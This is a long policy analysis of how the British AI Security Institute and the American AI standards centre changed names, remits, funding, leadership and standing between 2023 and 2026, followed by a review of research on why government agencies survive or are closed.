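Since 2023 the British institute has gained funding and moved closer to the Prime Minister. The American one has kept most of its tasks but lost leaders and staff, and it has stopped publishing its findings. Both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Neither has a statutory basis, so successive governments have renamed and moved them without a vote.

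| Date | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | |
| Later in 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| February 2025 | AI Security Institute | |
| June 2025 | | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| By October 2026 | | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

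### Britain: a narrower remit and no statute

The Foundation Model Taskforce was named after the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. Its mandate depended mainly on the support of Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, who had personally obtained the developers' promises of early access to their models. No law required the companies to keep those promises or a later prime minister to insist on them.

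The body survived the change of government in July 2024, and its name lasted another seven months. On 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Peter Kyle, the Labour technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* set out what would change in practice:

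- The institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.
- It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.
- It would gain a criminal misuse team, working jointly with the Home Office.
- It would work more closely with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

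Kyle also promised that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with a new team and two excluded subjects. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the staff were scientists who were already not looking into free speech or deciding what counts as bias, and that the new name matched what most people would expect of them. If he was right, the institute lost little of its existing work. But it did lose the option of expanding into bias and fairness, which critics thought the first institutes were neglecting.

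Kyle said the researchers wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control". This subject stayed in the remit, though it might have seemed too speculative for a security body, and it became the main theme of the institute's letter to the Prime Minister 21 months later.

The institute never received the legal basis that Labour had promised. The party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and ministers later promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, which would have made it harder for a later government to close. LabourList's opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained in December that the government had still not introduced a bill, blamed competing priorities, and proposed making the institute the regulator.

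A year later there was still no such law. Andy Burnham promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill when he set out his plans on 30 November 2026. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the bill toughens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It covers services that an AI-assisted attack might hit, but the announcement did not mention a law for the institute or for the developers it tests.

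### The move to the centre of government

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and reorganised AI policy the same month. The government abolished the science department, which had housed the AI Security Institute, and transferred responsibility for the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. This office combines the Prime Minister's staff with the core of the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other ministries. On paper, the institute had moved from a ministry to the organisation that serves the head of government, but the web page on which it published its letter to Burnham on 30 November still listed it under the old department.

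The July announcement, Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), is about a new AI Taskforce, except for one sentence near the end that mentions the institute. The new taskforce is unrelated to the 2023 taskforce, despite the shared name. Its remit is to transform public services and unlock growth, and its "fundamental purpose" is to direct and carry out the government's AI strategy. It also leads on the use of AI across the public sector.

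The AI Taskforce has strong standing. Its chair, Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, reports directly to the Prime Minister. The Taskforce reports to the Cabinet Secretary and to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who leads it and attends Cabinet. It is modelled on the Vaccines Taskforce of the COVID-19 pandemic, a small unit with clear accountability to the Prime Minister.

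The British arrangement therefore has the same tension as the Japanese and South Korean ones. A unit responsible for spreading AI through the economy now sits beside the body that warns about its risks, and the unit has more direct access to the Prime Minister. The announcement did not specify who the institute's directors would report to. If their advice has to pass through people whose success depends on faster adoption, those people may soften it. But they may also understand it better than a general-purpose ministry would, and the unit would take a large political risk if it ignored a serious warning.

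Reorganisation can also drive staff away. A researcher who could earn far more at an AI company may accept government pay because the work is interesting and the team is good. A new employer, new managers and months of uncertainty weaken both reasons.

The institute lost a senior full-time leader two months after the announcement, though apparently not because of the move. Jade Leung had been its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. On 23 September the Cabinet Office announced that she would step back from both jobs at the end of the month "due to personal circumstances". She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and took up a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

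Her new posts formally connect the institute with the Taskforce, so someone who understands the risks can raise them when the Taskforce plans to use AI more widely. But she had previously connected the institute directly with the Prime Minister, as a full-time official in both places, so the September change may have weakened the more important link. The government said it would appoint a new adviser "in due course", and much depends on whether that person knows the institute's work as well as she did.

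By October some people were asking whether the institute still suited its purpose. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, wrote that it kept Britain in touch with the United States and China as they developed more powerful AI agents, but was in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew. An institute that relies on developers to give it access voluntarily has reason to avoid upsetting them, and that becomes harder when politicians want it to say which of them need stricter rules.

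### From a trends report to a letter

In December 2025 the institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing. It found that the most advanced models succeeded at around 50% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2025, up from under 9% in 2023. Testers needed several hours to find a general way around one model's safety rules, compared with minutes for the previous generation. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the report was "not intended to make policy recommendations".

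The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, were more direct in their letter to the Prime Minister of 29 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as saying that today's safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". They also wrote that AI which improves itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". Their main conclusion was that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control it, though they called this highly uncertain.

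In the institute's trends report, the length of some hacking tasks that AI could complete on its own was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026, the institute had measured a doubling time of under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving even faster, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

The passages that Burnham read out assessed the risk and left him to decide what to do about it, so the institute had not started lobbying for a particular law. But a warning addressed to the Prime Minister is harder to leave unanswered than a set of charts, particularly once he has asked the institute to publish it. The best evidence that the institute's standing had risen since 2025 is that its directors were willing to write the warning and Burnham was willing to release it.

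The cabinet committee that Burnham announced the next day can settle disputes between ministers, such as the defence secretary and the chancellor, and other ministers must follow its decisions. The institute can test models and the AI Taskforce can push departments to use AI, but neither can settle such disputes. The committee is meant to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely", so ministers could use it to act on the institute's warnings or to set them aside in favour of growth. A prime minister can abolish the committee at any time.

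The institute's funding has grown too, though the yearly increase is unclear. In addition to the £120 million promised in October, the November Budget provided £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. That came on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The government has not said how much of the £500 million is for testing, and most of it could easily go to protecting hospitals and other public services.

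### The United States: familiar tasks under a new name

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he repealed President Biden's executive order on AI, and the future of the AI Safety Institute at NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, looked doubtful.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His statement was much more hostile than Kyle's had been. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" for too long and that standards of that kind would no longer limit innovators. Yet FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that the centre's main role was more or less the same. It would still:

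- evaluate models for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses
- make voluntary testing agreements with developers
- write guidance on the security of AI systems
- work with other agencies on evaluation
- serve as the industry's main contact in government.

A year later, in May 2026, NIST also removed "safety" from the name of a related body, its AI Safety Consortium, and asked for new members, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. NIST had founded the consortium in 2024 so that about 200 companies, universities and other organisations could advise on measurement. Its six task groups include one on risks and impacts, one on chemical and biological security and one on the bias and limitations of generative tools. The consortium thus kept bias as a subject under an administration that had attacked such work, while the British institute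 dropped the subject under a Labour government. However, the consortium had never been very visible and had published no record of its meetings or achievements.

The centre became more important in spring 2026 because of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. Trump had opposed government involvement in AI development, but in May his administration announced it would evaluate new models before their release. Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026) attributed the policy change to Mythos. It also quoted Chris Fall, the centre's new director, who called independent and rigorous measurement essential for understanding frontier AI and its implications for national security.

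By then the centre had renegotiated its testing agreements with developers and reported more than 40 evaluations. *Who is Arvind Raman?* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that it worked with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, and that its scientists examined unreleased models. A June executive order was intended to give the government more information about models before their release. So a year after the word "safety" was removed from its name, the centre probably had better access to models than in 2024.

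Its parent department, Commerce, also showed that it could act against the same companies. In June 2026 it briefly imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic, after a dispute about the company's models and the Pentagon. A developer that voluntarily shares its models with one part of a department may become more careful when another part can restrict its sales. It may also decide that refusing to cooperate would be unwise.

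### No permanent director and no publications

The centre's leadership became unstable at about the time its work became more important. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. Fall replaced him, then resigned in July after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent body, became acting director. He has a strong technical background as a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, but he can give the centre only part of his time. In early November the centre still had no permanent director.

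The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. In August, members of Congress began to ask why, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The centre cannot order a company to do anything, and publishing is one of the few ways it can influence developers without anyone else's permission. It could still be testing models and reporting to officials in private, but outsiders cannot tell how much work it is doing or how good that work is.

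Control over the centre was meanwhile moving from the Commerce Department to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters report based on the news website The Information. Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage the centre with him: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official gave poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason.

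Two former officials gave the Associated Press a similar account in November, saying staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

Both views are plausible, and the British institute moved in the same direction in July, though more openly. Burnham's government publicly announced where responsibility for the institute would lie, and four months later released the institute's warning. The American arrangement is informal and known mainly through unnamed officials, and it coincided with the end of publication. This difference matters because an outsider can hold a minister to a published reporting line but can't do much about an informal one.

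The arrangement also depends on who holds a few jobs. In November the administration replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. Nobody has said publicly whether Davies will also take over his share of the centre.

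The centre's latest name follows from the September 2026 executive order on the term "super intelligence". The order does not require changes to existing contracts, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, so it gave the centre no reason to reopen its agreements with developers. Besides changing the term, the new name puts "advancing innovation" before "standards", which came first in the previous name.

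### Bills to put the American centre into law

For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave the centre up to $10 million. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to provide the money through a separate decision each year.

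Obernolte himself said $20 million was not enough for everything the centre would have to do. He proposed giving it $100 million and removing a limit on how many technical experts it could hire, but withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman also wanted more than $20 million. They seem to have held back to keep the bill's broad support, not because they doubted the centre was worth having.

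Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had divided a 269-page draft into 11 bills, including this one, because a single bill would have had to pass through as many as eight committees. By mid-September none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December.

The most disputed part of the draft, which has little to do with the centre, would prevent states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. A separate bill from the same package, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers of the most advanced models to publish information, report incidents and accept outside reviews. If Congress combines these measures, the centre's legal basis will depend on the outcome of a much harder argument about state regulation.

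Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections of 3 November and take over in January 2027. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends will have to be reintroduced. Republicans hoped to pass the package before the handover, with $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a Russian newspaper report. That would be ten times the centre's present budget and, according to the Associated Press, more than the British institute receives.

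Trahan may prefer to wait. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audits of AI systems that help to build new models. House members from both parties have also founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of serious AI incidents. A well-funded centre could do this work for them. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects openings for legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain because Trump remains president (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

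### The White House czars

David Sacks, the first AI czar, was a special government employee, a status for temporary staff that limits how long they can serve. He left in 2026 when his term ran out, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Sriram Krishnan, the senior adviser on AI policy, left the same year. Both came from technology investment and had no background in testing models. Of the five parts of a mandate, Sacks's post was strong only in standing, which ended with his term. He has kept some influence through the president's council of technology advisers.

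Trump announced Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. In the month before, an Anthropic engineer had resigned with a public warning and six companies had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Clayton is a very different coordinator from Sacks. He runs the intelligence agencies, once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, and has three senior officials as vice chairs. According to MeriTalk, the Force reports to the president and the White House chief of staff.

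The Force's charter reportedly gives it a broad remit. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group will examine AI's risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and water supplies, as well as biological threats. It will consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Its report, due after 120 days, will also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the consequences of excessive regulation. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and Sacks takes part from outside.

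The Force's authority is much less clear. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no basis in statute. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said, "We still do not know what authority this new role will have". He asked whether Clayton would develop safety standards or review the most advanced models. Trahan objected that the Force lacked congressional backing, and another House Democrat, Josh Gottheimer, wondered whether it would be a public relations exercise.

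Scott Kupor, one of the vice chairs, gave a partial answer in an October interview, saying that the government would not simply rely on the companies' own assurances. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that he discussed independent auditors who would report to company boards, with the government able to check the results and enforce the law. These were options for the report, not powers that the Force already had. He also opposed slowing AI development broadly, arguing that America's rivals would continue.

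Checking the companies' claims would require people who can test models, and they work at the centre. Nothing public explains how Clayton, Kratsios, the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department divide responsibility for them. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that appointing intelligence and defence officials presents AI safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. If he is right, the Force may use the centre's results and give it even less reason to publish them.

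Trump had said the Force would report to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Stephen Miller replaced her within weeks of the Force's creation. The formal reporting line may be unchanged, but a coordinator without legal authority depends on the person who holds the chief of staff's post.

### The two mandates compared

| Part of the mandate | Britain, 2023 to late 2026 | United States, 2023 to late 2026 |
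|---|---|---|
| Remit | Narrower: serious security risks and loss of human control, without bias or free speech | Testing and voluntary standards throughout, with more emphasis on innovation |
| Authority | None over companies at any point; the promised law has not appeared | None over companies at any point; bills are waiting in Congress |
| Access | Voluntary and good, but dependent on American companies and the American government | Voluntary; probably better since spring 2026 |
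| Resources | Rising: £120 million promised in October 2026 and a share of £500 million | About $10 million a year, one-eighth of the British budget; no permanent director |
| Standing | Rising: moved to the Prime Minister's office, and its warning published | Closer to the White House, but informally and without publications |

The two countries' coordinators for AI as a whole are more alike. Each government wants its coordinating body, Vallance's Taskforce in Britain and Clayton's Force in America, to help the country succeed with AI, and neither body has a basis in statute. The Force reports to the president. The Taskforce reports to the Cabinet Secretary and the AI minister, though Vallance reports directly to the Prime Minister. The British government has kept safety mostly in the institute and growth in the Taskforce, so it is clear which body is responsible for a warning. The American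 Force has to consider both safety and growth, while the centre with the technical knowledge is small, has no leader and says little.

### Did dropping "safety" gut the role or save it?

Many people took the institutes' 2025 renaming as a sign that governments were giving up on AI safety. If removing the word "safety" severely weakened the role, the institutes should have lost tasks, money or access soon afterwards, and those losses should be traceable to the change.

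The British case doesn't fit this reading well. After February 2025 the institute lost two subjects it had hardly worked on and gained a team, money and a place near the Prime Minister. It also kept working on the loss of human control, which is among its subjects furthest from ordinary crime and national security. The government would have had little reason to publish the letter of November 2026 if it had wanted to end such work.

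In America, the centre's clear losses came too late for the change of name to explain them. The centre kept its tasks in June 2025, and over the following year it renegotiated its agreements and tested unreleased models. The losses came in 2026, with the dismissal in April, the resignation in July and the end of publication by August. They coincided with a contest over who should control the testing of powerful models, work that had become valuable after Mythos. The name may still have done some harm that outsiders cannot easily see. A researcher who cares about safety might not apply to a centre whose minister associates such work with censorship. People have left the centre, though the causes are unknown.

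The opposite reading, that the new names kept the role alive despite political hostility, fits the American case better than the British one. Trump had repealed the order behind the institute, and his commerce secretary, Lutnick, disliked what he thought it stood for. Renaming it let Lutnick claim to have reformed a Biden project while keeping its staff and almost all its work. The British institute faced no comparable threat, because the party in power had promised to strengthen it. Kyle probably chose his words more to win over people who associated "safety" with policing speech, and perhaps to please Washington.

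The American institute survived after its name changed, but that doesn't mean the new name saved it. Showing this would require evidence that the administration had seriously considered closing the institute and kept it because of the new name. Other explanations are at least as good. The centre was cheap, developers wanted a single contact in government, and Mythos gave even a sceptical president a reason to want testers.

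In June 2026, Republicans and Democrats on the committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the body in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The change of name may have helped, since some of the Republicans might have found it harder to vote for an AI Safety Institute associated with Biden. But support for such a law began before the name changed. Large technology companies had asked Congress for one in October 2024, when the institute still had its original name. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law establishing the body.

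## What makes a role keep its mandate?

Neither the British nor the American AI institute is established in law, yet both have outlasted the leaders who founded them. Political scientists have studied for half a century how long public bodies last and what ends them. They have mostly studied whether a body survives, which is easier to measure than whether it keeps its powers, staff and influence.

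### How long public bodies last

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, Kaufman (1976) found that of 175 US federal organisations that existed in 1923, 148 still existed in 1973. The other 27, about 15%, had ended. If the yearly risk of ending, r, was constant, then (1 − r)^50 = 148/175, so r is about 0.33%. At that rate, about half of the organisations would still exist after 200 years.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that agencies ended far more often than in Kaufman's study. Of the 426 federal agencies he followed, all created between 1946 and 1997, 251 (59%) had ended by the close of 1997. His paper gives the share as 62%, but *Bureaucratic Deaths* in The Wilson Quarterly gives the correct figure. His main statistical model covers 6,477 agency-years (an agency-year is one agency existing for one year). That works out at about 3.9 endings per 100 agency-years,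 more than ten times Kaufman's rate.

Much of the gap comes from how each researcher chose his sample. Kaufman looked at agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so an agency that Congress founded in 1935 and closed in 1960 doesn't appear in his data. He also covered only the executive departments, whose agencies may last longer than independent ones. Lewis included short-lived and independent agencies, but all the agencies he studied were fairly young. He accepted that agencies from before 1946 might have been more durable, partly because Congress created more of them by statute.

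An agency's risk of being closed also depends on its age. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) argues that this risk should start low, rise to a peak and then fall. Politicians need time to learn whether an agency is failing, because the scandals and disasters that would show it are rare. Closing an agency is also costly and hard to reverse, so they wait for more evidence. In data on 398 American agencies, the risk peaked about five years after creation, whereas an older theory held that it is highest just after creation and falls every year.

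The British and American institutes date from November 2023. If they followed this pattern, they would be most at risk around November 2028, the month of the next American presidential election. This is only a rough estimate, because studies disagree about how dangerous the early years are.

In *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, Greasley and Hanretty (2014) studied 723 British arm's-length bodies, which do public work at some distance from ministers. Between 1985 and 2008, 420 of them ended, or about 7.4 per 100 body-years. This figure differs from Lewis's partly because Greasley and Hanretty counted a merger or a new name as an ending, since the public then has to judge the body afresh. Lewis did not count a new name alone, so the renaming of the AI Safety Institute in February 2025 would be an ending only under Greasley and Hanretty's definition.

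None of these studies covers bodies quite like an AI institute. Lewis left out advisory commissions and research institutions, and Greasley and Hanretty left out units inside ministries. Their results are more useful for comparing kinds of bodies than for predicting how long an AI institute will last.

### A body can outlive its mandate

A government can leave a body in place but take away its money, staff or access to decision-makers. Carpenter and Lewis recognized that budget cuts could leave an agency effectively dead, but they excluded such cases from their count because they thought these were rare and often led to formal closure anyway. The exclusion matters more for AI institutes because their teams are small.

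Conversely, a government can abolish a body while much of its remit continues under another. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining functions to a new board in the transport department. The State Department absorbed the work of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1999, ending its separate identity, as Lewis noted in *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004).

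*Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) reviews twelve studies and proposes that researchers record every change to a body's structure, such as a new name, a new parent ministry or a lower rank, instead of asking only whether the body still exists. This would come closer to measuring a mandate, but it still would not show when an institute loses its testers or its access to models.

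Six things might help a body keep its mandate: a legal basis, its own budget line, its place in government, continuity among the politicians who oversee it, outside supporters, and an asset nobody else has. The evidence on each is mostly about whether bodies survive, so what it implies for their mandates is partly inference.

### Law and money

A statute takes a vote to undo, and it may also give a body allies, since the legislators who wrote the law have a reason to defend it. Lewis found that American agencies with a statute ended at about half the rate of those the executive had created alone. The review by Kuipers and colleagues includes six studies that tested whether a legal basis helps a body survive. Three found that it did, and three found no clear effect. Some of the benefit may come from broad support, which also makes a parliament more likely to pass a law for the body in the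 first place.

A separate budget line makes it harder for a ministry to quietly spend a body's money on something else, but the evidence that it prolongs the body's life is weak. Lewis estimated that agencies with their own budget line had a 13% lower risk of being abolished, a difference that could easily be due to chance. He used the budget line as a sign of an agency's size, so this was not a good test of financial independence. *The Politics of Agency Death*, by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, studied British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 and found some protection for those that depended less on money voted through the budget. An AI institute could not easily copy them, because charging developers for tests would give it one more reason to please the companies it tests.

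Carpenter and Lewis found that American agencies were less likely to be closed when the government had a large deficit. Closing an agency costs money at first, for instance in severance pay and in setting up whoever takes over its duties. These costs give less protection to an institute as small as the American one, because closing it would be cheap.

### Two offices in the White House

The Trump administration abolished the post of White House cyber coordinator in 2018. It could do so without asking Congress because no statute required the post. Congress later put a similar role into law, and a National Cyber Director took office in 2021. The president can still replace the director, as Trump did with Sean Cairncross in November 2026, but the post has continued into Trump's second term. Its holder has also gained new work, including helping to manage the American AI testing centre.

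Pandemic preparedness began the same way. Trump disbanded a White House pandemic unit in 2018, and after COVID-19, Congress passed a law in 2022 creating the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. According to the American Hospital Association's *White House creates pandemic preparedness office*, the office took over the work of the White House COVID-19 and mpox teams, and its first director was Paul Friedrichs, a retired major general. During the 2024 bird flu outbreak, it brought the health and agriculture agencies together, at first daily, to agree on the facts and who would do what.

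The office never had secure resources. Congress set it up without a budget, according to Goodman's 2025 CNN report, *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness*. Friedrichs estimated that fulfilling its whole remit would cost about $6.8 million a year, which Congress never provided. Most of its roughly 20 staff were on loan from other organisations, which kept paying their salaries.

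When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the White House could let the staff loans end without replacing the people. Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office*, an article by one of the office's former leaders, reports that six staff remained in January and all had left by the end of June. The law still required the office to exist, but a source who had worked inside the White House told CNN that it existed "in name only".

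Some of the work moved to the National Security Council, which advises the president. The work became harder for outsiders to follow because the public could request the pandemic office's records, but a different law protects the council's records from disclosure. The council's biosecurity chief, Gerald Parker, resigned in July 2025, which left both teams empty.

A year later, with Ebola spreading in Congo and measles in the United States, the administration put one health official, Sara Brenner, in charge of the office. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* quotes a former White House official who said that nobody could run it "as an army of one". CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally* reports that the administration also made her acting head of the Food and Drug Administration at the end of November 2026. It is unclear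 who runs the pandemic office now, though KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* lists Brenner as its director.

On both subjects, the same president's first administration abolished a role that had no basis in statute, and his second kept the statutory replacement, at least on paper. This suggests that a statute protects a post from being abolished. The pandemic law also let the White House revive the office without a new vote, and it gave Senator Patty Murray, who co-wrote it, legal grounds for her complaints. But it did not secure a budget or staff for the office, or ensure that the president wanted its advice.

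The difference between the two statutory offices must have other causes. During his campaign, Trump said he would probably disband the pandemic office, which he considered expensive and possibly wasteful. Its staff were also borrowed, which made it easy to empty. The bill that would put the American AI centre into law would not secure its money either, so the centre could end up in a similar position.

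### Place in government and changes at the top

Influence with the head of government depends on one person, so a body may be safer at some distance. Five of the studies that Kuipers and colleagues reviewed tested whether distance from ministers or the president helps a body survive. Three found that it does, and one found the opposite. The fifth, on bodies from Roosevelt's New Deal, found that insulation from the president endangered a body in its first six years but protected it later. A new AI institute may therefore do better to start near a leader who wants it and seek more independence once it is established. The British institute has so far moved in the other direction.

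Bodies that only give advice are easier to close. O'Leary (2015) found that advisory bodies were five times as likely as others to be on the British government's October 2010 list of public bodies to abolish or merge. The number of advisory bodies fell from 500 in 2010 to just over 100 about twelve years later, according to Civil Service World's *'Disruptive and damaging to morale'*. Greasley and Hanretty estimated that executive bodies and departments without a minister had a 46% lower yearly risk of being closed than advisory bodies. Regulators had about half the risk of bodies that represent consumers or other groups, probably because closing a regulator makes businesses doubt the government's promises.

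AI institutes run tests as well as giving advice, but in most countries nobody has to act on the results. On this evidence, Australia's proposed AI regulator would be harder to close than the institute meant to support it.

In the United States, agencies are more likely to be closed after a change of party. Lewis estimated that an agency's yearly risk of closure was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president who was in office when it was created. The risk also roughly doubled when one party held both the White House and Congress, since the agency's defenders then had less power to block its closure. An agency created while one party held both was about 20% less likely to survive ten years if the other party then took control of both.

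British evidence on this looks different. Greasley and Hanretty found that it made almost no difference whether a government's politics were far from those of the government that founded the body, and O'Leary found no significant effect of political turnover in 2010. But James and colleagues found that new ministers often closed agencies that previous ministers created, particularly when the agency got a lot of media attention. Meeting its performance targets did not protect an agency, and the replacements performed no better.

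These results can be consistent if the danger in Britain comes more from a minister who wants a visible achievement than from a rival party. Labour kept the AI Security Institute after taking power in the 2024 election, and the largest reorganisation came in July 2026, when one Labour prime minister replaced another.

Greasley and Hanretty also suggested that British bodies may survive by adapting to what a new government wants. An institute that dropped a subject ministers disliked in order to stay open would count as a success in a study of survival, even though it had given up part of its remit.

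### Supporters and scarce skills

Outside supporters can make a body politically harder to close. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four* (2012) compares four federal agencies that Congress tried to eliminate in the 1980s and 1990s. Three closed, including the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science. The National Endowment for the Arts survived, which the paper attributes partly to the active network of people and organisations around it. Four cases are too few to rule out other explanations, such as the endowment's popularity with voters.

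AI institutes have an unusual difficulty because their best-organised supporters are the companies whose models they test. Those companies backed a law for the American institute, but they might stop supporting it if its tests repeatedly produced unwelcome findings.

Scarce skills should protect a body because a government that closes it cannot quickly replace them, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. In Greasley and Hanretty's data, bodies set up to provide expertise had about a 24% lower yearly risk of closure than bodies that represented interest groups, though the difference was statistically uncertain. The Office of Technology Assessment had plenty of expertise, but Republicans closed it when they took control of Congress. They resented its move into subjects such as health care, which they thought went beyond its original remit.

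An agency's expert findings can also make it enemies. In the mid-twentieth century, the Bureau of Agricultural Economics annoyed members of Congress with unwelcome forecasts of cotton prices, and a powerful farmers' federation opposed it too. President Eisenhower's agriculture secretary, Ezra Taft Benson, abolished the bureau and gave its work to two other services. An AI institute could make similar enemies if its tests delayed a popular product.

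Skilled staff may do more to keep the work going than to keep the organisation open. The plan to move senior officials from the American centre to the White House suggests that the government wanted their skills but did not need them to stay at the centre.

### How the AI bodies score

The table applies the six causes to seven national institutes. For five of the causes, a score reflects how much protection each institute seems to have. The column for the sixth, changes at the top, shows what each institute has been through since it began work.

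| Institute | Legal basis | Own budget | Place in government | Changes at the top | Outside supporters | Scarce asset | Mandate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | None | Partial | Strong | New party, then new leader | Partial | Strong | More money and standing; narrower remit |
| United States | None | Weak | Partial | New party | Strong | Partial | Tasks kept; leaders and publications lost |
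| South Korea | Strong | Unclear | Partial | New party | Unclear | Unclear | Gained a statute |
| Canada | None | Strong | Weak | New leader | Unclear | Unclear | No clear change |
| Japan | None | Unclear | Partial | New leader | Unclear | Partial | No clear change |
| France | None | Weak | Strong | New leader | Unclear | Partial | No clear change |
| Australia | None | Partial | Weak | None | Unclear | Weak | Still being set up |

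The British case fits the idea that place and scarce skills matter. The institute had a team that ministers could not find elsewhere, and it gained money and influence under two further prime ministers. It did so without a statute, so a statute is not necessary while the government is friendly. It is still unknown whether the institute could do without one under a hostile government.

The American case fits less well. The centre had no statute, the president was hostile to the order behind it, and one party controlled both the White House and Congress. In Lewis's model, the president's party and unified control together more than triple the yearly risk of closure. The centre nevertheless kept its tasks and probably improved its access to models. Its strong outside supporters did not prevent it from losing its directors or ending its publications. The reasons it stayed open may have little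 to do with what would have kept it effective.

South Korea's institute has had a statute only since January 2026, which is too recent to show how much a statute helps. Canada's institute has the most secure budget of the seven, set for five years, but there is no public sign that this has given it more influence.

These cases don't show which causes matter. By early December 2026, the ten AI bodies with working staff had a combined age of only about 20 years, and none had closed. If their yearly risk of closure were as low as in Kaufman's sample, the chance of seeing no closures would be 94%. At the average rate in Lewis's data it would be 45%, and at the rate for British arm's-length bodies 22%. The record is therefore compatible with institutes typically lasting anywhere from less than ten years to centuries.

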